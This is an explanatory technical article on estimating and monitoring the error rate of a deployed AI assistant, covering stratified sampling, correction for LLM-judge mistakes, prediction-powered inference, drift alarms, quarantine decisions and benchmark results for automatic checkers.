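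AI systems get some kinds of question wrong more often than others. Say billing questions make up 10% of the traffic, and 11% of the answers to them are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. A random sample of 500 answers contains about 50 on billing, so the estimated billing error rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. In a stratified sample, the operator chooses how many answers to draw from each group, for example 250, and weights each group's error rate by its share of the traffic to estimate the overall rate. The overall estimate becomes only slightly more precise, but the margin for billing shrinks to about 4 points.

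The operator can also draw more of the answers that already look suspicious. As before, the checker flags 6,700 answers a day (1,800 of them wrong) and passes 93,300 (200 of them wrong). If specialists check 250 from each group, a typical result looks like this:

| Group | Answers that day | Checked | Wrong | Each checked answer stands for | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,700 | 250 | 67 | 26.8 | 1,796 |
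| Passed | 93,300 | 250 | 1 | 373.2 | 373 |

The weighted error rate is 2,169 out of 100,000, or 2.2%, compared with 68 out of 500, or 13.6%, without weights. The weighted estimate's margin of error is about half that of a random sample of the same size. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) proves that such an estimate is correct on average however bad the automatic labeller is, as long as the operator knows each item's chance of selection.

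That chance must never be zero. An operator who reviews only flagged answers will never find the 200 errors the checker missed. One sampling scheme in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of text labelling by language models, therefore mixes targeted selection with 10% uniform sampling.

The estimate in the table depends heavily on the single wrong answer among those the checker passed. With none, the estimate would have been 1.8%, and with two it would have been 2.5%. Random samples have a similar weakness. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a set of job postings in which 13% belong to the category of interest, and a language model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings contains about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected result depends on them. When an estimate depends on only a few cases, the usual confidence interval tends to be too narrow.

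Pinterest has used a weighted sampling design daily for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. Estimating an AI's error rate involves the same sampling problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score. This put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as selecting by views alone. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the interval around the estimate by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few rarely selected posts carried very large weights. When the risk score deteriorated, the estimate remained almost unbiased, but the interval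 widened by up to 63%.

### Why complaints are a biased sample

Customers choose which answers to rate, so their ratings are not a random sample. Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers a day and 2% of them are wrong. If one in ten customers who receive a wrong answer presses thumbs-down, and one in 245 who receive a right answer presses thumbs-up, there would be 200 negative and 400 positive ratings a day. A third of the ratings would be negative, far above the 2% error rate. In this example customers rate 0.6% of answers, which is about the rate that *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports for turns in a coding assistant at Google.

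User ratings can also understate the error rate. A customer who is wrongly told they have 30 days to cancel may press thumbs-up because they like the answer and won't discover the error until the bill arrives.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a live system with a satisfaction rate of 34% according to its ratings and 83% after correction. The 83% is a model's estimate, taken from an earlier publication describing their method. When they tested the correction with simulated ratings on a public dataset, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their model was off by 4 to 13 points when it started from a rough idea of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, and by 22 to 33 points without that information. It is impossible to tell from ratings alone whether a system is bad and all its users are equally likely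 to respond, or it is good and its dissatisfied users respond more often, because both cases can produce the same counts.

Complaints are still useful for finding errors. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they could use the user's feedback, yet LLM judges often preferred the answers written without it. An operator can combine complaints with random sampling by treating the 200 answers with a thumbs-down as a separate stratum, checking all of them, and drawing a random sample from the other 99,800.

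### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An LLM judge can score many more answers than specialists can, although *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) notes that its cost grows in proportion to traffic, so in practice most traffic still goes unscored. The judge's errors also distort the result. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the share it flags is

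0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%.

The dashboard would show more than three times the real error rate, and even a perfect assistant would appear to be wrong 5% of the time. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests reverses the calculation:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. (Several papers on LLM judges treat a correct answer as the positive case, which swaps sensitivity and specificity.)

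The operator has to estimate both accuracy figures from answers that people have labelled. Suppose the judge flags 5 of 100 right answers, which gives a specificity of 95%. In another sample of 100, it might have flagged 3 or 7. With 3 flagged, the corrected error rate would be 4.3%, and with 7 it would be −0.4%, which is impossible. If people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the margin of error on the corrected rate is about 5 percentage points either way, and scoring more live answers with the judge barely reduces it.

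*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used estimates of the judge's accuracy to correct the rate at which models recommended items missing from a catalogue. On a film dataset, one of those estimates relied on only three human-confirmed cases of a missing item, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative corrected rates to zero. It computes confidence intervals by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, redrawing both the data and the judge's accuracy each time, so the intervals include the uncertainty about the judge.

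Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a rule for dividing the labelling effort. In this example, the rule calls for labelling about ten right answers for each wrong one, because false flags cause most of the uncertainty. They tested the method on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It removed most of the bias, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on this data was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based only on the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

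Asking the judge about the same answer several times adds less information than it seems to, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when the calculation treated correlated verdicts as independent, intervals that should have contained the true error rate about 95% of the time did so only 48% to 59% of the time.

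### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many judge scores with a few human labels to estimate the error rate, without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the judge scores all 100,000 answers and flags 6.7% as wrong. Specialists check a random sample of 500 from the full 100,000 and find 12 wrong (2.4%). The judge had flagged 40 of those 500 (8%), so its rate in the sample is 5.6 percentage points too high. Plain PPI subtracts that excess from the judge's rate for all traffic, giving an estimated error rate of 6.7% − 5.6% = 1.1%.

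That is an overcorrection. The sample happened to contain more flagged answers than the traffic as a whole (8% against 6.7%), so it probably contained slightly too many wrong answers as well. But only 27% of flagged answers are wrong, so a surplus of 1.3 points in flags should lower the estimate by about a quarter of that. A refinement called PPI++ includes this factor, usually written λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in the sample).

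With λ at 0.27, the estimate is 2.4% − 0.35%, or about 2.05%. The operator should set λ from earlier data, since tuning it on the same labels can bias the estimate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the methods mathematically. They prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no labels the tuned version is as precise as any method can be in large samples. Their formulas give these margins for the running example, with 500 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge scores:

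| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±1.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.3 points |
| Plain PPI | ±1.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.1 points |

The judge's 100,000 verdicts a day add only about as much precision as another 146 human labels would. If its specificity were 99.5%, the 500 human labels combined with its verdicts would give as precise an estimate as nearly 1,700 human labels alone. When errors are rare, an operator who wants a better estimate should first reduce the judge's false flags. Dobi and colleagues reached the same conclusion and write their labelling prompts mainly to reduce false flags.

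Researchers have also applied PPI to weak judges. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used it on about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbots, where GPT-5.2 agreed with people only 68% of the time. The paper also trained a filter to find the comparisons where agreement was likely. Most such work assumes that people choose what to label without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) is one of several recent papers that relax this assumption.

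The two methods fail under different conditions. PPI needs fresh labels. If the error rate rises to 10%, the judge flags 13.5% of answers, and subtracting the old excess of 4.7 points gives an estimate of 8.8%, which is too low. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula still gives the right result (here 10%) as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

An upgrade to the assistant can change how accurate the judge is. If the judge's sensitivity drops to 60% while the error rate stays at 2%, the formula with the old figures gives 1.3%, so the upgrade looks like an improvement. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar case in biology questions. On a scale where 0 means a verdict carries no information and 1 means it is always right, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another.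 Using the same correction for both models led to the wrong conclusion, with high confidence, that the better one was worse. Fiedler advises measuring the judge separately on each model before comparing them.

### Faults that disappear in the average

A fault that spoils 0.8% of answers raises a 2% error rate to about 2.8%. (A routing fault at Anthropic in August 2025 at first affected about 0.8% of one model's requests.) To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the operator needs about 6,000 correctly labelled answers from before the change and another 6,000 from after it. At 500 a day, each set takes 12 days to collect.

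Raw judge scores can be enough to detect a change in the error rate, because a constant bias doesn't hide it. But the share of answers the judge flags rises only from 6.7% to 7.4%, so the operator needs about 23,000 scored answers in each period.

Suppose the fault affects only one route, such as questions from business customers, which gets 4% of the traffic. The fault spoils a fifth of the answers there, raising the route's error rate from 2% to about 22%. About 50 labelled answers from that route in each period are enough to detect the increase.

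The operator doesn't know in advance which route will fail, so they need to monitor all of them. With 25 equal routes and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm per comparison is 72%. A Bonferroni correction keeps that chance below 5% but raises the requirement to about 85 answers per route, or about 2,100 in all, which is about a third of the original 6,000. The overall test works better if the fault affects all routes equally, so it makes sense to keep it as well. Splitting by version is also useful, particularly during a canary release, when a new version handles a small share of traffic.

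*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested monitors on a stream of scored answers in which one topic had a fault that a cheap judge could not detect. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild version of the fault, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when a stronger judge scored 30% of the items.

Splitting results by language can be just as revealing. In *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, Meng (2026) asked a bank-lobby assistant 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but scores on 14 questions differed between languages, in one case by 9 points. With so few questions, some of the gaps may be ordinary variation between runs.

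### Alarms that tolerate constant looking

A control chart plots the error rate over time and marks a limit that a healthy system rarely exceeds. With 500 labels a day and a normal error rate of 2%, a common choice is to raise an alarm at 20 or more wrong answers in a day. A healthy system would then trigger a false alarm about once in 300 days. If the error rate rose to 2.8%, the chart would take about two weeks on average to raise an alarm, because each alarm depends on a single day's count.

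A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence across days. Each day the operator adds the number of wrong answers to a running total, subtracts 12 (halfway between the 10 expected normally and the 14 expected with the fault), and resets the total to zero if it is negative. An alarm limit of about 11 gives a similar rate of false alarms and cuts the average delay to roughly six days. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as this trade-off between false alarms and delay. It warns that successive scores may depend on each other, a possibility that simple charts like these ignore.

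With a dashboard, it is tempting to do something worse and rerun an ordinary significance test each time a new score arrives. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments, repeating a test at the 5% level on a moving window at every observation raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Sequential tests avoid this by working like a bet. The operator starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is 2%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 1.4 (2.8% divided by 2%), and each right answer multiplies it by about 0.992 (97.2% divided by 98%). If the claim is true, the bet is fair, so the chance that the stake ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks it. If the error rate is instead 2.8%, the stake reaches £20 after about 2,100 answers, or just over four days.

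That calculation assumes the fault is there from the start. The stake shrinks while the system is healthy, so after ten fault-free days, a fault takes about 13 days to detect. CUSUM avoids this by resetting to zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a sequential guarantee with PPI. At each step in their test, the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 with labels from another model. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 when the monitor used only the true labels. With a stronger labelling model, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450. Part of the delay occurs because they measure the average error since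 monitoring began, and the lower error in the early steps keeps that average down.

Their rule raises an alarm only when the data show that the error rate is too high. hamel.dev recommends investigating when the lower end of a quality score's confidence interval falls below the threshold, which is nearly the opposite. With 500 labels and 98% of answers right, the lower end is 96.4%, so a threshold of 97% would trigger an investigation even though the service is fine. That is suitable for prompting someone to look at examples, but an automatic rollback needs evidence that the error rate is too high.

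### Finding out what changed

A rise in the measured error rate can come from the questions, the system or the judge. If billing questions double from 10% to 20% of traffic, the overall error rate climbs from 2% to 3% even though no type of answer has become worse. Three checks help to separate the causes:

| Check | Questions changed | System changed | Judge changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore stored answers with today's judge | No change | No change | Scores move |
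| Run stored questions through today's system and have people grade the answers | No change | Grades move | No change |
| Recalculate today's error rate with last month's mix of topics | Back to normal | Still high | Still high |

The last check works only for shifts between known topics. A new type of question needs its own sample.

Li automates the first check. The monitor keeps 200 stored answers with fixed human labels and has the current judge rescore one of them after every five live items. Because the stored answers and their labels never change, only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the labels. If the alarm on the stored answers sounds before the main alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the monitor attributes the main alarm to a change in the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the alarm to a change in the system.

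The hardest real test was a new prompt that made the judge stricter, which made a healthy product appear to get worse. When the monitor waited up to 300 items for the second alarm, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all runs on another. With a simulated change in the judge and only 50 stored answers, rescored a quarter as often, the main alarm usually sounded first, so the monitor wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. The recommended set-up cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. A version at 21% of the cost missed most real faults.

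If the system and the judge change together, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, so the operator has to check the system again after dealing with the judge. Stored labels also go out of date when the company changes its terms, and a judge given the new terms will seem to have drifted.

Pinterest checks the labels before treating an alarm as real. Dobi and colleagues relabel the same sampled posts and send the ones that most affect the estimate to experts. They are particularly suspicious of sudden rises, because labelling errors tend to inflate the estimate when violations are rare.

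### From an alarm to a rollback or quarantine

The right response depends on the cause. Rolling back to an earlier version helps if a release caused the fault, but not if the help pages are out of date or customers have started asking harder questions. If the judge has changed, the operator should restore or remeasure it and not change the product.

Quarantine takes a model or route out of service until somebody has examined it. The business route handles 4,000 answers a day, and the suspected fault would add 784 wrong ones. At £50 each, those errors would cost £39,200 a day. Sending all the route's questions to staff costs £8,000 a day at £2 each, but saves £4,000 by preventing the usual 80 errors. The net cost is £4,000 a day, so quarantine is worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 10% chance of being real. Suspending the whole service on the same evidence would be much harder to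 justify.

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes an open-source tool that automates this step. A model enters service only after a person has approved its test results. If its score later falls below a set threshold, the tool suspends it until it is re-evaluated. But the four small judges in the study matched the human labels on only 51.5% to 69.1% of yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would match about half, so a rule that relied on the weakest judge would suspend models almost at random.

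The alarm system also has to detect when scores stop arriving. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a live ranking service that sorts each scoring call into one of four outcomes: a usable score, a reply without the probabilities it needs, an unreadable reply, or a failed call. The service's target is a usable score from 99% of calls over seven days. It has one alert with a short window to detect sudden outages and another with a longer window to detect a slow decline.

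The operator also needs a rule for ending a quarantine. Meng's framework stores each failure with its question, language and version, and reruns it after the repair, but passing old cases doesn't show that the route is healthy. If 59 new answers in a row are correct, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. A healthy route with the usual 2% error rate would pass that test only 30% of the time, so the operator should use a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

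## Controlled tests of automatic checkers

The running example assumes a checker that blocks 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Researchers measure how well real checkers do by running them on outputs that people have already labelled as right or wrong. The results vary widely with the kind of checker, and at least as much with the material available to it for checking an output.

### Rules and similarity scores

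Coded checks are good at flagging the faults they cover. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) used them on the outputs of two small models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. On the task of answering from supplied documents and citing them, Qwen 2.5 7B passed 26 cases at first, but only 9 after Commey added some general-purpose rules to the user's prompt. But checking only that a citation is present doesn't show whether the cited page supports the sentence.

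Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether similarity scores can separate supported answers from hallucinations, meaning answers with claims that the source doesn't support. To compare an answer with its source, the method turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close the lists are. Sinha combined this similarity score with two related scores and set the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations. The table shows how many supported answers the same threshold would block.

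| Test set | Examples | Where the errors came from | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 595 | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | 238 | Biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | 300 | Answers by six language models | 88% |
| HaluEval | 629 | Answers by ChatGPT | 100% |

The artificial errors were easy to catch because a swapped answer differs visibly from its document. ChatGPT's errors stay close to the source's wording, like a reply with "30 days" in place of "14 days". The WikiBio figure is uncertain because 92% of those texts contained errors, leaving only about 20 correct texts that could be wrongly blocked.

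GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge on HaluEval, wrongly flagged only 7% of good answers but missed a third of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that embeddings set to catch the same share of hallucinations would block about 78% of good answers. The judge is clearly better, but at that miss rate the support service would release about 660 wrong answers a day instead of 200.

### Small trained checkers

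Operators can also train a smaller model just for this job. *SIRIN* (2026) compares several on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported passages in each answer. The scores below give the percent chance that a checker ranks a random flawed answer as more suspicious than a random good one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Checker | Question answering | Summaries | Text written from data |
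|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained | 81.6 | 63.0 | 49.0 |
| ModernBERT-large, trained | 80.2 | 62.2 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 76.1 | 64.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 93.5 | 91.8 | 93.4 |

Training turned Qwen3-4B from a mediocre judge into a good one. DeBERTa and ModernBERT, roughly a tenth of its size, stayed weak on summaries even after training. It's less clear how well such gains carry over to other kinds of text, or even to another training run. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) trained detectors in a similar way, five times for each model size, and at each size, one of the five detectors failed in use. The detector used to select answers for repair missed 203 that people had marked as hallucinated.

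Small checkers also struggle when a claim depends on several facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested whether checkers could judge if a document supported a claim, using 1,749 labelled claims from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. On a scale that combines missed errors and false blocks, where 100 is perfect, the specialised MiniCheck 7B scored 81.2, compared with 86.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 85.4 for OpenAI's o1. MiniCheck trailed most on claims that required several steps of reasoning, and extra training on invented multi-step examples improved its results on those claims. Putting nine worked examples in the prompt improved 11 of the 12 large models tested.

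An entailment model, which only decides whether one text follows from another, can sometimes match an LLM judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) combined such a model's verdicts into a graph of claims and evidence. On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph found 92.7% of the marked errors and the LLM judge found 91.5%. The graph raised 5.6 false flags per error-free answer and the judge raised 7.5. These are averages, but blocking every flagged answer would probably stop most good answers with either checker. On 200 pairs of summaries, the graph hardly separated good from bad. It flagged 96% of the bad summaries and 92% of the good ones because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

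### Compliance with a written policy

Policy checkers decide whether an output breaks a rule the operator wrote. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark of nearly 60,000 cases, each pairing a policy with a record of an AI agent's steps. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports a test of its checker on 12,000 of these cases. The starting version missed 9.9% of violations (505) and wrongly flagged 9.0% of compliant cases (619).

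Most of these cases were poor tests. The visible record settled whether the agent had broken the rule, and agreed with the label, in only 4,640 of them. In another 207, it pointed to the opposite of the label. On the 4,640 clear cases, a revised checker missed 3 of 1,090 violations. That figure somewhat overstates the checker's accuracy, because the developers had used feedback from the evaluation to choose their prompts. The result still suggests that many of the original "errors" were cases that no checker could have decided from the record.

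*AdaGuard* (2026) tests checkers on 500 compliant and 500 violating examples, each with its own policy. When AdaGuard-8B flagged an example, it was right 96% of the time, but another checker caught more violations.

Real policies also have rules that refer to other rules. A broadband company might allow free cancellation within 14 days unless the customer has moved, in which case a different clause applies. *SafePyramid* (2026) has three levels of difficulty, and specialised guard models with configurable policies were competitive only on the easiest. Their performance fell sharply when rules depended on one another or when the policy introduced an unfamiliar framework. An operator with a long policy should therefore test exceptions and cross-references separately.

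### What a judge has to receive

The main experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, published in October 2026, varied only what an LLM judge received. A "blind" judge got the output, usually with a list of error types to look for, and in some tests the question too. An "informed" judge got the same prompt plus the material the output had to be consistent with, such as the retrieved passages, the news article behind a summary or the user's instructions. Kumar and colleagues used seven public datasets covering question answering, summaries, translation, claim checking, instruction following and arithmetic. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they repeated parts of the work with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

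In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give a cost. The judge flagged no problems with this careful answer in three separate runs without the passages, but when given them, it identified one that listed a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

On 1,100 claims with human labels, the three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The score is the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims left unflagged, so guessing scores 50%. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash, but the best and worst judges were only about 2 points apart without the document. Adding the document cut false flags on supported claims from 43% to 15%. These figures imply that the judge with the document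 still missed between a quarter and a third of the unsupported claims.

The number of extra errors the source helps a judge find is hard to measure because it depends on what counts as a match. On 400 RAGTruth answers with 562 marked errors, the share found rose from 65% for the blind judge to 91% for the informed judge when a small language model decided whether a complaint matched a marked error. When any overlap with the marked text counted, the blind judge scored 95% and the informed judge 92%. Blind judges quote so much of each answer that they are bound to overlap with the errors. The source more clearly reduces false alarms. On 632 sentences from news summaries, the judge flagged 80% of the correct ones without the article and 31% with it, though it also caught slightly fewer of the bad sentences with the article.

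Many test pipelines keep a correct answer for each question, but also giving it to the judge doesn't always help. When Kumar and colleagues added a good human-written summary to the article, false flags rose from 31% to 70%. They explain that a sentence can be faithful to the article without appearing in the summary. On factual questions with a single right answer, however, a reference answer helped more than the source did (91.9% against 85.2% on the same measure).

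Replacing the true source with an irrelevant document raised false complaints to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 for the blind judge and 7.5 for the informed one. Hiding the true source among up to ten irrelevant documents lowered error detection by only 2 to 5 points. When given just the sentences closest to each claim, about a tenth of the source, the judge kept 98% of its detection but made slightly more false complaints. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.4 to 2.9 per good answer and barely affected detection.

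### When the complaints go back to the model

Some gates send the problems the checker flags to the model and ask for a new draft. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three tasks and scored the revisions automatically, mainly with programs and answer keys. They avoided a second judge because it might share the first one's mistakes and count them as improvements. The blind judge received only the response for instruction following, the question and answer for question answering, and only the worked solution for arithmetic. The table shows the share of requirements met, or answers correct, after one round of revision with Gemini as the judge.

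| What the model received | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original outputs) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from the blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Complaints from the informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Faults identified from the known answer | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The blind judge can't reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones, but it flags errors anyway, and the model tries to fix whatever it flags. In the instruction-following test, the original responses met about five requirements for each one they failed, so false alarms could break far more requirements than correct flags could fix. The model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. When it was only told to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the other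 146 were side effects of other edits. Further rounds made the responses worse. On a subset of 300, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

In a more realistic version of the test, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if those were in a hidden system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. The question-answering test is also realistic, since the judge lacked only the source. There, the blind judge's complaints led to a loss of 3.7 points, compared with 3.0 for a bare instruction to revise, so much of the loss may come from asking for a revision at all.

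A judge can have the source and still not be good enough. With Gemini as the informed judge, question answering improved by 1.3 points, which is within the noise, and arithmetic got slightly worse. With Claude Haiku 4.5, question answering improved by 15.7 points and arithmetic by 5.7. Blind complaints from Haiku lowered scores on all three tasks. Acting only on Gemini's most serious blind complaint cut the harm by about 60%.

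The study started from a theory of regulators, devices such as thermostats that keep a system within limits, but only 32 of the 81 numerical predictions that the team wrote down in advance and tested met the bar they had set. The gap between blind and informed judges is much better supported, because it appeared with both judge families. Before an operator lets a judge trigger rewrites, it would be sensible to compare those rewrites with the original outputs and with the results of a plain request to revise.

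### Position, length and a preference for its own text

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because it comes first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this bias in 21 judges as part of a study with about 541,000 judgments. They presented each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of that. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured one position about 62% of the time and Qwen 3 8B about 69%. Both gave nearly identical verdicts when they judged the same cases again, so repeating a test doesn't reveal the bias.

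The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped. Earlier work cited by Norman and colleagues found that this raised a judge's consistency from about 60% to 85%. It is more important for harder cases, since swapping the order changed 25% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on difficult questions with a correct answer, compared with 8% on ordinary chatbot answers. Position bias matters when an operator compares two versions of an assistant, but it doesn't affect a gate that grades one answer at a time.

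Studies from 2023 found that judges strongly preferred longer answers, but Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. They used only one set of instructions, so an operator with a different rubric should still check for length bias, for instance by comparing verdicts on short and long answers of equal quality.

Judges also tend to overrate text from their own model. One remedy is to use a judge from another model family, or several judges. Engineers at Airbnb repeat a comparison with different judges before they trust it. Saberidokht writes in *From weeks to a day* that a statistically significant difference isn't worth acting on if it reverses when the judge changes. The post doesn't report how often such reversals happen.

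Changing the judge removes a preference for its own text, but not mistakes that different models share. The earlier finding that at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong mathematics answers shows how common shared mistakes can be. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examined 84 news summaries where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the human label. When people reviewed these cases, they rejected the models' shared verdict in 14 of them. A judge from another company would not have exposed those errors, but a rule, an answer key or a person might have.

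### Languages other than English

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges beyond English or in languages with little training data. One paper found that judges' consistency across 25 languages averaged about 0.3, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Neither a larger model nor multilingual training reliably fixed this. Another paper found that GPT-4 gave inflated scores, especially in languages with fewer resources or non-Latin scripts, so a monitor could give an assistant high scores in languages where it works badly.

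Of the review's 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with people or known answers, but some did so only in English. One paper used a judge to rate dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. The review recommends having competent speakers of each language check a sample, and using simple text-matching scores alongside the judge to catch replies in the wrong language variety. It doesn't measure how much these steps help.

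In a translation test by Kumar and colleagues, giving the judge the source text reduced the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 percentage points for two of the three language pairs. Both pairs were translations from English. They suspect that the source text made the judge focus on meaning rather than on faults in a language it handles less well.

### When the judge itself changes

Many operators rent their judge from a supplier, who can update it without notice. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks in March and April 2026, so they couldn't measure how much a given judge changes over time. But they did measure how a planned upgrade to a newer model can affect results on JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard questions with objectively correct answers. Agreement with the labels beyond chance (again from 0 to 1) rose from 0.49 to 0.61 when they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4,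 but fell from 0.47 to 0.37 when they replaced GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers had switched off the newer models' reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

The choice of test can hide such changes. On MT-Bench, which contains human preferences between chatbot answers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same, at 0.45 and 0.46. An operator who tested the upgrade only on MT-Bench would conclude that it made no difference.

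Scores also change when nobody updates anything. At Airbnb, the same judge's scores drift by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the improvements engineers are looking for are only 1% to 3%. About three-quarters of the reference answers that language models write for these tests also change from run to run. Saberidokht's team now stores every reference and score and reuses them when the inputs and settings are the same. This removes a lot of noise, because more than half of the outputs from competing versions are identical. Stored scores can still be wrong, and if the supplier changes the model without changing its name, the store would mix scores from the old and new models. Rescoring a few stored answers with known labels, as in the drift test described earlier, would reveal the change.

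### How good are the human labels?

All of these accuracy figures depend on labels that may be wrong. Seo and colleagues had four language models check their 1,749 claims, then examined 344 cases where a model gave a well-argued verdict that contradicted the label. They judged that 117 of the labels (6.7% of the whole set) were wrong and that another 159 cases (9.1%) were ambiguous. The two people examining each case initially agreed only 52% of the time. After the corrections, MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth among nine checkers.

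This way of finding bad labels favours the models. It only checks labels that a model disagrees with, so it can't find labels that are wrong in the same way as the models. Atasoy and colleagues had a similar problem when they reviewed disputed labels on two sets of news summaries. Where both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases on one set and 87% on the other. But the reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they could read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. If they still disagreed after discussion, a vote decided the label, and the models had two of the five votes.

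DoorDash, the US food delivery company, began to doubt its labels after a search-ranking model trained on them had only a 56% chance of ranking a relevant result above an irrelevant one. Miao and Song (2026) describe the audit that followed in *LLM-as-a-Judge*. The company had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the same results as its human raters, for 6,824 judgments in total. Disagreement was low for clearly relevant results but above 30% for those that people had graded mostly relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant. Staff from several departments then reviewed 35 cases by hand and decided the human rating was wrong in 19.

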